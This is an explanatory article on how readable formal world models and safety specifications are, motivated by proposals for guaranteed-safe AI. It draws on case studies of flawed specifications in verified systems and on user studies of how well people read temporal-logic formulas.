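# Whether people can read and check formal world models and safety specifications

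## What people must read before a safety proof can be trusted

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check by computer, to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, compilers and aircraft controllers, and some researchers now propose it for AI systems that could do serious harm. A safety proof needs two formal texts in addition to the system itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave and respond to the system's actions. The safety specification is a formal statement, in terms of the world model, of which outcomes are acceptable. People have to read these texts because a computer can check that the conclusion follows from them, but not that they mean what their writers intended or are true of the world.

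### Verification and validation

Engineers call the two checks verification and validation. Verification shows that a system satisfies its specification relative to the model. Validation checks that the model and the specification express what people meant and what is true of the world. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized validation as "am I building the right product?" and verification as "am I building the product right?", and GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions.

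NASA's *Product Validation*, a guide for its engineers, makes the same distinction. Verification there means showing that the product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation means comparing the product with what its users expect, in the setting where they will use it. Some products pass verification but fail validation, which NASA warns can lead to redesign or even the end of the project. Such failures can occur because verification, as defined in the glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025), compares the output of one activity with the specifications that earlier activities produced. If the earliest document is wrong, every later step can match the one before it and carry the mistake into the finished product.

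Validation cannot be wholly formal, because it compares a specification with an intention or a piece of the world. Under the definition in *Validation Obligations* (2021), someone has to judge informally whether the consequences of a specification agree with observation or with what future users expect. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, recounts a similar point that the logician Robert Pollack made in 1998. A computer can check whether a proof follows the rules of a formal system, but no formal system can settle whether the proven statement means what people claim it means. The manual of Lean, a widely used proof checker, likewise says that its check is meaningful only to someone who believes that the formal theorem matches its informal meaning.

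A proof can be correct in every line and still be worthless if its model is wrong. It shows only that the system meets the specification if the surroundings behave as the model describes. If they behave otherwise, the proof is still valid but doesn't establish whether the actual system is safe. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page about a verified operating system, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

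Contradictory assumptions are the extreme case, since any claim can be derived from them. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a work on detecting subverted compilers, rules this out by using a program to find, for each set of assumptions, a small mathematical structure in which they all hold. This shows that the assumptions are consistent, but not that they describe real compilers. For that, the work can offer only informal reasons, including the insight its author gained when one planned proof became three.

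### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the fullest proposal for applying this method to AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by seventeen researchers. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, since testers may miss a failure. They want each such system to come with a quantitative guarantee, built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces the guarantee, at best as a proof and otherwise as a bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple wrote from ARIA, a British research funder that set up its Safeguarded AI programme on the same lines.

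An appendix to the paper defines these terms formally. A policy π, which is the AI system's way of acting, takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens and what the system observes next. The output is a set so that modelers can express uncertainty they cannot assign probabilities to. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

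This definition has no symbol for the actual world. An informal criterion links the world model to it: the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and should err toward covering too much. A small error need not invalidate the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But this bound falls quickly as n grows. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, it is about 37 percent, and someone still has to justify the value of ε.

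The paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model, and separately ways of obtaining a specification, by how much safety each would give if it worked. A number in one ranking does not correspond to the same number in the other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges who go by intuition and preference |
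| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural-language text that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models "fully audited by human domain experts" | Handwritten formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Logic at the top level, with neural components for some human concepts |
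| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that an AI synthesized and people audited, every one |
| 6 | | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |

An audit is validation by people, with or without tools, and a domain expert is someone who knows the field but need not know formal logic. World-model Level 3 therefore depends on someone such as a virologist or a signaling engineer reading a probabilistic causal model and noticing what is wrong with it. When a language model writes the world model as a probabilistic program, Dalrymple and colleagues place the program at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people have audited it.

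Similarly, the AI-written parts in Specification Level 5 rank above the narrow, handwritten formulas of Level 3 only if people audit every part. This is demanding because machine translations into formal language are mostly well formed but often wrong in meaning, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies. Auditing every part may also not be enough, since each can be right while the combination fails to express what its readers had in mind.

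The higher world-model levels only partly remove the need for people to read the model. Physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to supply. The paper suggests Level 5 for a system's sensors but rules out that level of rigor for social phenomena. Level 3 looks like the highest practical level for an AI system that deals with people. Even at Level 3, according to the paper, a highly accurate model of human behavior is unlikely to be readable. It proposes that the model list the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and that the verifier check the system against each one.

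A separate ranking of verifiers runs from 0 to 10, where Level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read and check. According to the paper, Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of software can check them instead of a person. There is no such substitute for people reading the model and the specification.

### The trust base

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. AI agents helped write the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long, and the whole effort took 102 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not inspect the proof, because Rocq, a proof checker, checks it. People must still trust Rocq, the precise wording of the theorem, and the formal model of the machine on which xv6 runs.

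Those items belong to the trust base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean, but that the proof does not establish. Researchers usually call this the "trusted computing base", a term that *QED at Large* traces to John Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) calls it the main threat to the validity of a formal verification result.

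*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs for seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system). They include that about 340 lines of assembly code on one processor family, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware all work correctly, and that any device that can write to memory directly behaves well. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model, which seL4's developers know is incomplete. The developers also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that their proof checker works, but they worry much less about these two assumptions and advise readers with doubts to question the others instead.

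Defects have turned up in the parts of verified systems that the proofs assume or leave out. By its own count, the seL4 project has found no functional defects in verified code since the 2009 proof, but small defects in every class of code or assumption the proof left out, including the hardware assumptions and the startup code. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the formal processor model that RISC-V's governing body had adopted. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists the modeling of the source and target languages among the places where an error could lead a verified compiler to produce wrong code.

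For a safety proof about a system that acts in the physical world, the trust base has these members:

- the world model, with its constants and its omissions. *Granite* (2026), on verified processors, lists "the model of the external world" by name;
- the safety specification;
- the link between each symbol and a thing in the world, for instance whether `brake_on` means that the brakes grip or only that a computer has sent the command;
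- components that have no formal model, such as a linker or a physical chip;
- the proof checker and the logic behind it;
- the software that displays formulas. Freek Wiedijk showed in 2012 that proof assistants could print a formula that they could not read back correctly, so that a person might approve something other than what the computer had proved;
- the match between the system that engineers verified and the one they installed.

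Engineers can shrink or test several of these by technical means. An audit covers the world model, the specification and the meaning of the symbols. The seL4 developers check their own specification by testing code they have already proved correct, to find out whether the kernel's interface does what they intended, regardless of what the specification requires.

### Temporal logic in brief

Many safety specifications concern order and time, such as a requirement that an event never happen or that one event follow another within ten seconds. Temporal logic is a family of notations for such statements. A formula is true or false of a trace, which is one possible run of a system written as a sequence of states. Four operators are the most common. In the traces below, the first state is the present, and commas separate the states.

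| Formula | Meaning | A trace on which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `G down` | always: `down` holds now and in every later state | down, down, down, down, … |
| `F down` | eventually: `down` holds now or in some later state | up, up, down, up, … |
| `X down` | next: `down` holds in the state after this one | up, down, up, up, … |
| `bell U down` | until: `down` holds at some point, and `bell` in every state before it | bell, bell, bell, down, … |

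`F down` is true if the gate is down at some point, however late, even if it rises again afterwards. `bell U down` is false if the bell rings forever and the gate never comes down, although English "until" doesn't always imply that it will. `p → q` means "if p, then q" and is true whenever p is false, so `G(p → q)` holds on every trace in which p never occurs. Researchers have tested experimentally how reliably people read such formulas.

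Signal temporal logic adds time intervals in real numbers. `F[0,10] down` means that the gate is down at some moment within the next 10 seconds. It holds if the gate comes down at 9.5 seconds and fails if the gate first comes down at 10.5. `G[5,20] down` means that the gate is down at every moment from 5 to 20 seconds from now. It holds, for example, if the gate closes at 4 seconds and opens at 21. *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) specifies that intervals include their endpoints. An operator without an interval covers all time from now on.

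"Now" means the moment when the formula is evaluated. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines `p U[a,b] q` as true at time t if q is true at some time t₁ between t + a and t + b, and p is true at every moment from t up to t₁. So p must hold from t, even if the interval starts later. In `G(near → F[0,10] down)`, a new ten-second window starts at every moment when `near` is true. The notation has no X ("next") operator, because continuous time has no next instant. Some authors write □ for G and ◇ for F.

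### A constructed example: the level crossing

In this invented example, a single railway track crosses a road, and a gate can close the road. When a train passes a sensor 600 m before the road, a controller starts to lower the gate, which takes 10 seconds to close. The controller keeps the gate down until the train has cleared the road. Trains run at up to 40 m/s.

The controller is the system to verify. The world model describes the train, the sensor and the gate. It has two named conditions: `train_in` is true while any part of a train is on the road, and `gate_down` is true while the gate is fully closed. The safety specification is one line:

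`G(train_in → gate_down)`

In words, the gate is down whenever a train is on the road. The proof is short. A train at 40 m/s takes 15 seconds to cover 600 m, and a slower train takes longer. The gate is down after 10 seconds and stays down until the train has gone. So the gate is down at least 5 seconds before the train reaches the road, and `train_in` is never true while `gate_down` is false.

Now suppose that the formal texts contain four errors. With any one of them in place, a verifier can still report success.

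The specification contains `G(train_in → F gate_down)` where it should contain `G(train_in → gate_down)`. This formula requires that whenever a train is in the crossing, the gate is down then or at some later time. A run in which the train crosses in front of an open gate satisfies the formula if the gate closes a minute later. The formula is a misformalization, a well-formed formal statement that does not mean what its informal source means. The source might be "when a train is in the crossing, the gate comes down", which could mean either formula.

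(B) In the world model, the train waits before the road until the gate is down. A modeler might write this in good faith, having learned that train drivers must not enter an open crossing. But then `train_in` cannot become true while the gate is up, whatever the controller does. A controller that never lowers the gate passes verification, because the modeled train waits forever and the situation in the rule never arises. This is called a vacuous pass. A real train that brakes at 1 m/s² from 40 m/s needs 800 m to stop, and the sensor is only 600 m from the road, so a train that began braking at the sensor could not stop in time.

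(C) Nothing requires the gate to reopen. A controller that closes the gate on the first day and never opens it again satisfies the rule but makes the road useless. In formal methods, the rule is a safety property, which forbids certain events. The specification also needs a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen. The xv6 theorem has the same limit. It restricts what may appear on the screen after a user types a command, so a machine that never displays anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich acknowledge this and note that the real system does produce output when run.

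(D) The line now carries trains at 70 m/s. The model was accurate when its author wrote it, and the specification states exactly what the railway wants. Neither text has changed, and every step of the proof remains valid for trains at up to 40 m/s. But a train at 70 m/s reaches the road 8.6 seconds after it passes the sensor, 1.4 seconds before the gate finishes closing.

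## Flawed specifications and models that passed verification

Errors like those at the level crossing have occurred in real systems, and some stood for years behind a correct proof. One way to sort them is by what someone has to correct:

- a wrong statement is a misformalization, like the extra `F` in the crossing's rule. Someone has to rewrite the formula;
- a missing requirement is a formula that nobody wrote, such as the rule that the gate must reopen. Someone has to add it;
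- a false assumption is an untrue part of the world model, for instance that trains wait at an open gate or never exceed 40 m/s. Someone has to change the model;
- a gap between model and code means that the program that runs differs from the one in the proof. This would happen at the crossing if the installed controller ignored the sensor for a few seconds after a restart. Someone has to change the code.

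In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for flaws in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems less than two years old. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several servers and came with a machine-checked proof. The team read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets, cuts disk writes short and simulates operating-system errors. The team found 16 bugs: 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools, and 11 in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk.

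### Wrong statements

Chapar's developers also verified small client programs that use the system. In one, a user uploads a photo and then a post that announces it. Another user reads the post and, if it announces the photo, reads the photo too. Chapar should provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause, so the photo should be there. But the program checked that the post was not empty, which was already certain at that point, so the check would have passed even with the photo missing. Fonseca and colleagues fixed it by replacing the name `post` with `photo`. A reader who asked what could make the check fail would have found the error within a few lines.

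A wrong statement also helped to hide Selfie, an attack on TLS 1.3, a protocol that encrypts web traffic. Several teams had formally analyzed TLS 1.3 before the standard came out in 2018. In 2019, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on an option that lets two machines authenticate each other with a secret key they already share, instead of with certificates. Each machine treats any message that passes the check as coming from the other holder of the key. If one machine acts as both client and server, an attacker on the network can send that machine's messages back to it, and the machine will open a session with itself and treat it as a session with its partner.

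Careful readers could see this flaw. Drucker and Gueron discovered the attack by identifying a gap in the existing proofs, according to *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*.

Nadim Kobeissi, who co-wrote one of the earlier analyses, explains in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) how his team missed the attack. In their symbolic model, which treats encryption as unbreakable, the team wrongly counted authentication as correct not only if the key authenticated the client to the server, but also if it authenticated the client to itself. In their computational model, which is closer to real cryptography, they assumed that each key belonged to exactly one client and one server. The attack could not occur under that assumption, but the assumption was false because the TLS 1.3 standard did not require it.

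Kobeissi argues that the attack barely affects the value of the proofs, because a client that talks to itself will soon receive data it cannot use and the session will fail. He adds that every analysis stated which message flows and attacks it covered, and that none claimed to exclude this one. Drucker and Gueron are considering networks where every machine is both client and server, such as peer-to-peer systems, where a client talking to itself is less odd. Kobeissi is right that the proofs remain valid for what they cover. But he also writes that his team inadvertently built the protection into its computational model, and the team could not have declared a limit it had not noticed. Showing the model's assumptions more plainly might have helped the people who wrote it notice this one.

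### Missing requirements

Networks sometimes deliver a packet twice, and clients resend requests that seem lost, so a server can receive the same request more than once. IronFleet's servers recognize duplicates and ignore them, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved from the specification that a counter running on IronFleet could reach any value after a single operation.

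IronFleet's developers said they had known of the omission and did not consider it a bug. They had set out to prove linearizability, which means roughly that clients cannot tell the group of servers from a single server, and they did not understand this to include protection against duplicates. They added that an application could provide the protection itself. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect such a system to provide it, and admitted that they had not noticed at first that the specification lacked it.

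Both sides agreed on what the formula meant but disagreed about what it should have required, so making it easier to read would not have settled the dispute. In general, legibility does little to reveal omissions, because a reader can understand every line of a specification without noticing that a requirement is missing. The developers eventually added a comment in the source code warning that the specification does not cover duplicates, which at least lets later readers see the omission and question it.

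### False assumptions

Two separate proofs supported the security of WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi networks. One covered the handshake, in which a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 He and colleagues proved that this key stays secret even if an attacker alters or replays messages, as *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) recounts. The other proof covered the encryption that uses the key, and it holds if no nonce, a number that accompanies each encrypted message, is used twice with the same key.

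In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that devices could break this condition. A device installs the key after the third message, starts its nonces from the beginning, and sends the fourth message. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point sends the third again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its nonces, so it encrypts new data with nonces it has already used.

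The key reinstallation attack came twelve years after the handshake proof, which *Falling through the KRACKs* describes as hard to understand but apparently correct. The attack does not break the secrecy of the negotiated key. Vanhoef's 2017 slides for *Key Reinstallation Attacks* list one proof for the handshake and another for the encryption, but nobody had proved that the two were secure in combination. A reader of either proof alone would have found no mistake. Finding the flaw required checking whether a device that follows the handshake always meets the encryption proof's condition on nonces. A clear list of assumptions would have made that question easier to ask, but answering it required knowing what a device does when the third handshake message arrives twice.

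Researchers later modeled WPA2 in Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, and let the attacker exploit repeated nonces. Tamarin then found the key reinstallation attacks in the model without countermeasures. Such attacks are hard to rule out even for people who know where to look. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found new variants that got around their own countermeasures.

Tests with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, exposed false assumptions about hardware in CompCert. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the machine instructions it produces behave as the source program does. Csmith's developers compiled each random program with several compilers and compared the results, since a disagreement means that at least one compiler is wrong.

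In two of the bugs, CompCert reserved a large block of memory with an instruction whose number field was too small for the block's size. One such instruction contained the number −44,432, but a 16-bit field goes down only to −32,768. CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted this limit because its developers relied on the assembler, which processes CompCert's output, to reject out-of-range numbers. The assembler did reject them, so the omission did not lead to a wrong program.

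*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes two later errors of this kind. Some of CompCert's pseudo-instructions, which stand for several real instructions, overwrote registers that the formal model treated as unchanged. The bug that Kaashoek and Zeldovich found in the RISC-V processor model is another error of this kind. A processor model that omits a limit or a register looks normal to a logician. A processor engineer with the manual could notice the error, but only if they can read the model.

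### Gaps between model and code

All 11 shim-layer bugs were mismatches between how the shim behaved and the behavior the verified code relied on. Five concerned communication, three the disk, and three limits on resources such as memory. Fonseca and colleagues report that nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang.

Verdi's shim, for example, read each client's request with one call to the operating system. The call sometimes returned only part of the request, which crashed the server. The shim also erased the old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another Verdi bug was in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, this code used up the memory set aside for function calls, and the program's proof did not cover memory use.

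The sorting can be ambiguous. One bug in Chapar counts as a gap if one blames the code, but as a false assumption if one blames the model. Chapar's algorithms need a reliable network, but the shim sent updates by UDP, which can lose packets or deliver them twice. An old update could therefore arrive again and overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever the communication properties in their model hold. They proposed some fixes to the code, such as no longer using UDP, and another to the model, which would allow messages to arrive out of order.

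Most of the wrong results that Csmith's developers got from CompCert came from unverified code at the source end of the compiler. This code translated the programmer's text into the formal representation where CompCert's proof starts, and it contained six bugs. One affected a function that checks whether −1 is at most the result of a true-or-false test, which is 0 or 1. The function should always return true, but the compiled version returned false because the translation had lost the sign. CompCert's main developer later extended the verified part of the compiler to cover such conversions.

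Monniaux and Boulmé describe a similar error. When a program had two arrays with the same name, CompCert used the size of the outer one instead of the inner one and reserved three bytes instead of four. They also quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, who said that using CompCert would not complete seL4's chain of proof because the two projects use different logics and he could not be certain that they make the same assumptions about C. Each project's proof can be correct even if their formal versions of C differ.

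Such gaps still appear in implementations of Raft, the protocol that Verdi also uses. Raft has a formal specification, and Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs written to follow it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it benefits if readers conclude that specifications are not enough, but it also says that implementations would have many times more bugs without a formal specification.

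The three bugs in verification tools do not fit any of the four kinds. Two of them combined to make IronFleet's verification report success for any program, including one that asserted an obvious falsehood. The prover that came with the system could not start because its package contained incompatible libraries. The program that managed the verification stopped reading after the message that verification had finished, so it missed the next message, which reported the prover's failure. Someone reading the specification could not have known that no proof existed.

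### Which flaws a reader could have caught

Clearer specifications could have prevented at most 2 of the 16 bugs in the three distributed systems, and one of those two was an omission. The wrong check in Chapar's client and the faulty definition of authentication in TLS 1.3 were both written down, where a reader could have found them. Readability therefore matters a great deal for catching wrong statements. It also matters for catching false assumptions, if the reader knows the subject.

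Readability does little to help people find gaps between a model and its code, because the text they read may be entirely correct. Testers can still use a readable model to decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that developers state formally what the verified code expects of the shim, so that a testing tool can check the shim separately. Their tool, which focuses on boundaries like the one between verified code and shim, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

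Readers can miss errors even in a text that is easy to read. Chord is a protocol by which computers arrange themselves in a ring and find data without a central server. Its inventors described it in a paper, using pseudocode and ordinary prose, and claimed that seven properties were invariants, meaning they always hold. The paper won an award in 2011 for its lasting influence. Pamela Zave then checked a small model of Chord in Alloy, a modeling language with a tool that searches every case up to a chosen size. She found that the protocol was incorrect even under its inventors' assumptions and that none of the seven properties always held, as *It Takes a Village* (2025) recounts.

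Here the error was in the protocol, and automated checking found it after readers had missed it for about a decade. In *How to Make Chord Correct* (2015), Zave reports that modeling the original protocol and testing its claims "was not difficult", but that repairing it and proving the repair correct was. The proof rests on an invariant that does not resemble any of the seven originally claimed. Her later paper, *Reasoning about identifier spaces* (2016), pairs an informal proof for rings of any size with an Alloy check of small ones. The informal proof explains why the protocol works, which the Alloy check does little to show, but she calls the check an indispensable guard against human error.

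*Correctness of the Chord Protocol* (2017) proves that Chord maintains its ring if no computer ever leaves after joining. This restriction appears in the paper's list of contributions, but someone who read only the title would expect a much stronger result, because the original protocol was meant to repair the ring after failures.

### Why the cases give no error rate

Calculating how often verified systems contain such flaws would require knowing how many have undiscovered ones. Any survey before 2017 would have counted WPA2's handshake as a success. The choice of systems would also affect the result, because Wi-Fi and TLS are so widely used that they attract attackers and researchers, while a flaw in an obscure verified program may go unnoticed because nobody looks for it. Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how many bugs they missed and that three systems are too few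 to generalize from confidently.

The proportions of each kind of flaw are also unreliable, because searches that rely on testing tend to find gaps in code and miss errors of meaning. Most of the eleven shim bugs crashed or stalled a server, which testers notice quickly. Neither of the two specification bugs made a server misbehave, so testing the running servers would not have revealed them. The low count of specification bugs is therefore weak evidence that specifications are rarely wrong.

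### The record of the proved parts

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the three verified systems and found none in their core protocols. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems that do similar work, and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems have more features and far more users. The absence of protocol bugs is still impressive, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

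CompCert's record is similar. Csmith's developers reported more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used. A compiler's middle stages rearrange a program to make it faster. The developers found errors there in every compiler except CompCert, which has a proof covering those stages. By early 2011 they had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong output.

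According to a comment under the blog post *Trust, But Verify*, Csmith later found missing cases in CompCert after the compiler gained a longer type of integer. In those cases the compiler stopped with an internal error, which is much safer than silently producing a wrong program.

Engineers now rely on CompCert's record in nuclear plants. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes its use for safety control software and cites tests with generated programs in which its bug rate was orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary compilers. The engineers also strictly avoid CompCert extensions that its proof does not cover.

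Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to make an ordinary program fail, but a verified component can violate a proved property only if the specification or the verifier also has a matching flaw that hides the mistake. IronFleet's specification had a flaw that would have hidden a mistake in the protection against duplicate requests, but its programmers had written that protection correctly, so its servers did not execute requests twice.

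## Experiments on how well people understand formal notation

A reader could have found the wrong check in Chapar's client, or the extra `F` in the level crossing's rule, but only by understanding the line correctly. Researchers have tested since the 1990s how well people understand formal notation. The results depend heavily on what the researchers asked people to do with a formula. The faulty crossing rule, `G(train_in → F gate_down)`, can illustrate three reading tasks:

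- paraphrasing, which means saying in English what the formula says. A correct answer would be "whenever a train is on the road, the gate is down then or at some later time";
- judging a trace, which means deciding whether one particular run satisfies the formula. A run in which the gate closes only after the train has crossed does satisfy it;
- judging a guarantee, which means deciding whether every run that satisfies the formula is acceptable. Here the answer is no, because of that same run.

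An audit depends on judging guarantees, which is harder in principle than the other two tasks because it concerns all possible runs. A specification is inadequate if it allows even one bad run, so no number of good runs can show that it is adequate. Someone could paraphrase the crossing rule perfectly, judge every trace they were shown correctly, and still wrongly approve the rule because they never thought of a gate that closes late.

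### Paraphrasing formulas and judging traces

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people put formulas into English, write formulas from English sentences, and judge whether traces satisfy a formula. They used linear temporal logic, which has no time intervals. The project began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing the logic, and no one pointed it out, though some of the audience knew the logic.

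The work took two years and had four rounds. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and a program favored the questions that produced the most disagreement. The researchers chose the most revealing questions for the later rounds, which involved 57 students, then 29 researchers who already knew some temporal logic, and finally 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short and described three colored lights or, in the last round, the engine, door and headlight of a locomotive.

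| Group | Wrong when judging a trace | Wrong when paraphrasing a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |

The percentages for traces come from dividing the errors that Greenman and colleagues list by the number of answers.

Readers had the most trouble with "until". The formula `bell U down` requires the gate to come down eventually, but about half of the 57 students accepted formulas of this kind as true even if the second event never happened. Others thought the bell had to stop when the gate came down, which the formula does not require.

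Another common error was to read "always" into a formula that lacks it. Without the `G`, `train_in → gate_down` applies only to the first state of a run and does not cover any later train. Four of the researchers misread a similar formula as applying to every state. Some people also applied a correct condition to the wrong state, for instance by applying the right-hand side of an implication to the next state instead of the current one.

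People made some subtle errors when writing formulas. One task was to write a formula requiring the red light to be on in exactly one state. Several people, including two formal-methods researchers, wrote the equivalent of `F(red and X G not red)`. They seem to have assumed that `F` refers to the first state in which the light is on. The formula requires only that there be a last state in which the light is on, so the light could flash on and off many times before then.

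People probably did worse at writing formulas than at reading them partly because English leaves out things that a formula has to state. A writer has to supply the missing operators, while a reader only has to interpret the ones on the page. For example, "When a train is on the road, the gate is down" has no word that corresponds to `G`. Leaving out `G` was the most common error in written formulas, and it occurred at least once on every writing question in every round.

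The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Someone can paraphrase `red U green` as "red is on until green is on" without knowing whether green must ever come on. And 18 of the 57 students' formulas were correct for a reasonable reading of the English that the researchers had not intended. But even without those, about 40 percent of that group's formulas would have been wrong.

An error rate of 15 percent among researchers is high for one-line formulas. If someone independently misread each formula with that probability, they would read all ten formulas in a ten-line specification correctly only about 20 percent of the time. However, Greenman and colleagues chose their questions because earlier students had disagreed about them, so people probably misread ordinary formulas less often.

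### Judging what a specification guarantees

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could judge guarantees. They first surveyed papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret. None of the 25 had tested that claim on anyone but its own authors.

Their experiment had 62 participants, whom they recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw a grid on which a blue team was playing capture the flag, along with a specification in signal temporal logic that limited how blue could move. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases, chosen at random from 60. There were three possible answers:

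- the specification is valid, because blue wins under every plan that satisfies it;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because blue can follow it and still lose.

Participants earned money for each correct answer, and the best scorers could earn a bonus. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33 percent. Answering "valid" every time would have beaten the average participant, with a score of about 50 percent, because half of the cases were valid.

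The specifications appeared in three formats: raw formulas, indented English text, and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats. Since the text version used words instead of symbols, this suggests that participants struggled mainly with working out what the conditions allowed, rather than with unfamiliar symbols.

Participants were also biased toward accepting specifications. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly (effect size 0.82) and misjudged those that let blue lose (effect size −1.12). The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which gives the right answer for a valid specification but the wrong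 one for a specification that also permits a losing plan. An auditor with this habit would do worst on flawed specifications, which are the ones an audit is meant to catch.

The answer format may have exaggerated the bias. A participant who noticed that a specification was flawed but chose the wrong reason would still get the case wrong, and this kind of error was possible only with invalid specifications. Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed the trace judgments that Greenman and colleagues collected, which had only two possible answers. People gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones in every case except one, in which a group judged traces that violated the formula. So there is some evidence of the bias even without a third answer, but it is weaker.

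Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (effect size 0.09). The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident overall, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A small difference could have gone unnoticed in such a small group, but the result does not support relying on experts' confidence in their own answers. Participants with greater familiarity tended to score higher, though the correlation was modest (0.28) and scores varied widely among the 13 familiar participants.

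In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these judgments by having people work through examples. The experiment used a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to its opponents. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

A control group only answered whether each specification was valid. Two other groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They had to draw three winning paths to call a specification valid, or one losing path to call it invalid, and all the paths were supposed to satisfy the specification. For one of these groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that did not.

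The control group got 62 percent right, the group that drew paths without feedback 66 percent, and the group with feedback 67 percent. All three did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The groups were small, with about 15 people each after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who had given up. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the effect of drawing paths with feedback could be between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit.

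The paths participants drew help explain their wrong answers. In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification they were meant to follow, which means that many participants had trouble even with single paths. But drawing correct paths did not ensure a correct judgment. When the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They could find winning paths that obeyed the specification, and then wrongly concluded that all paths obeying it would win.

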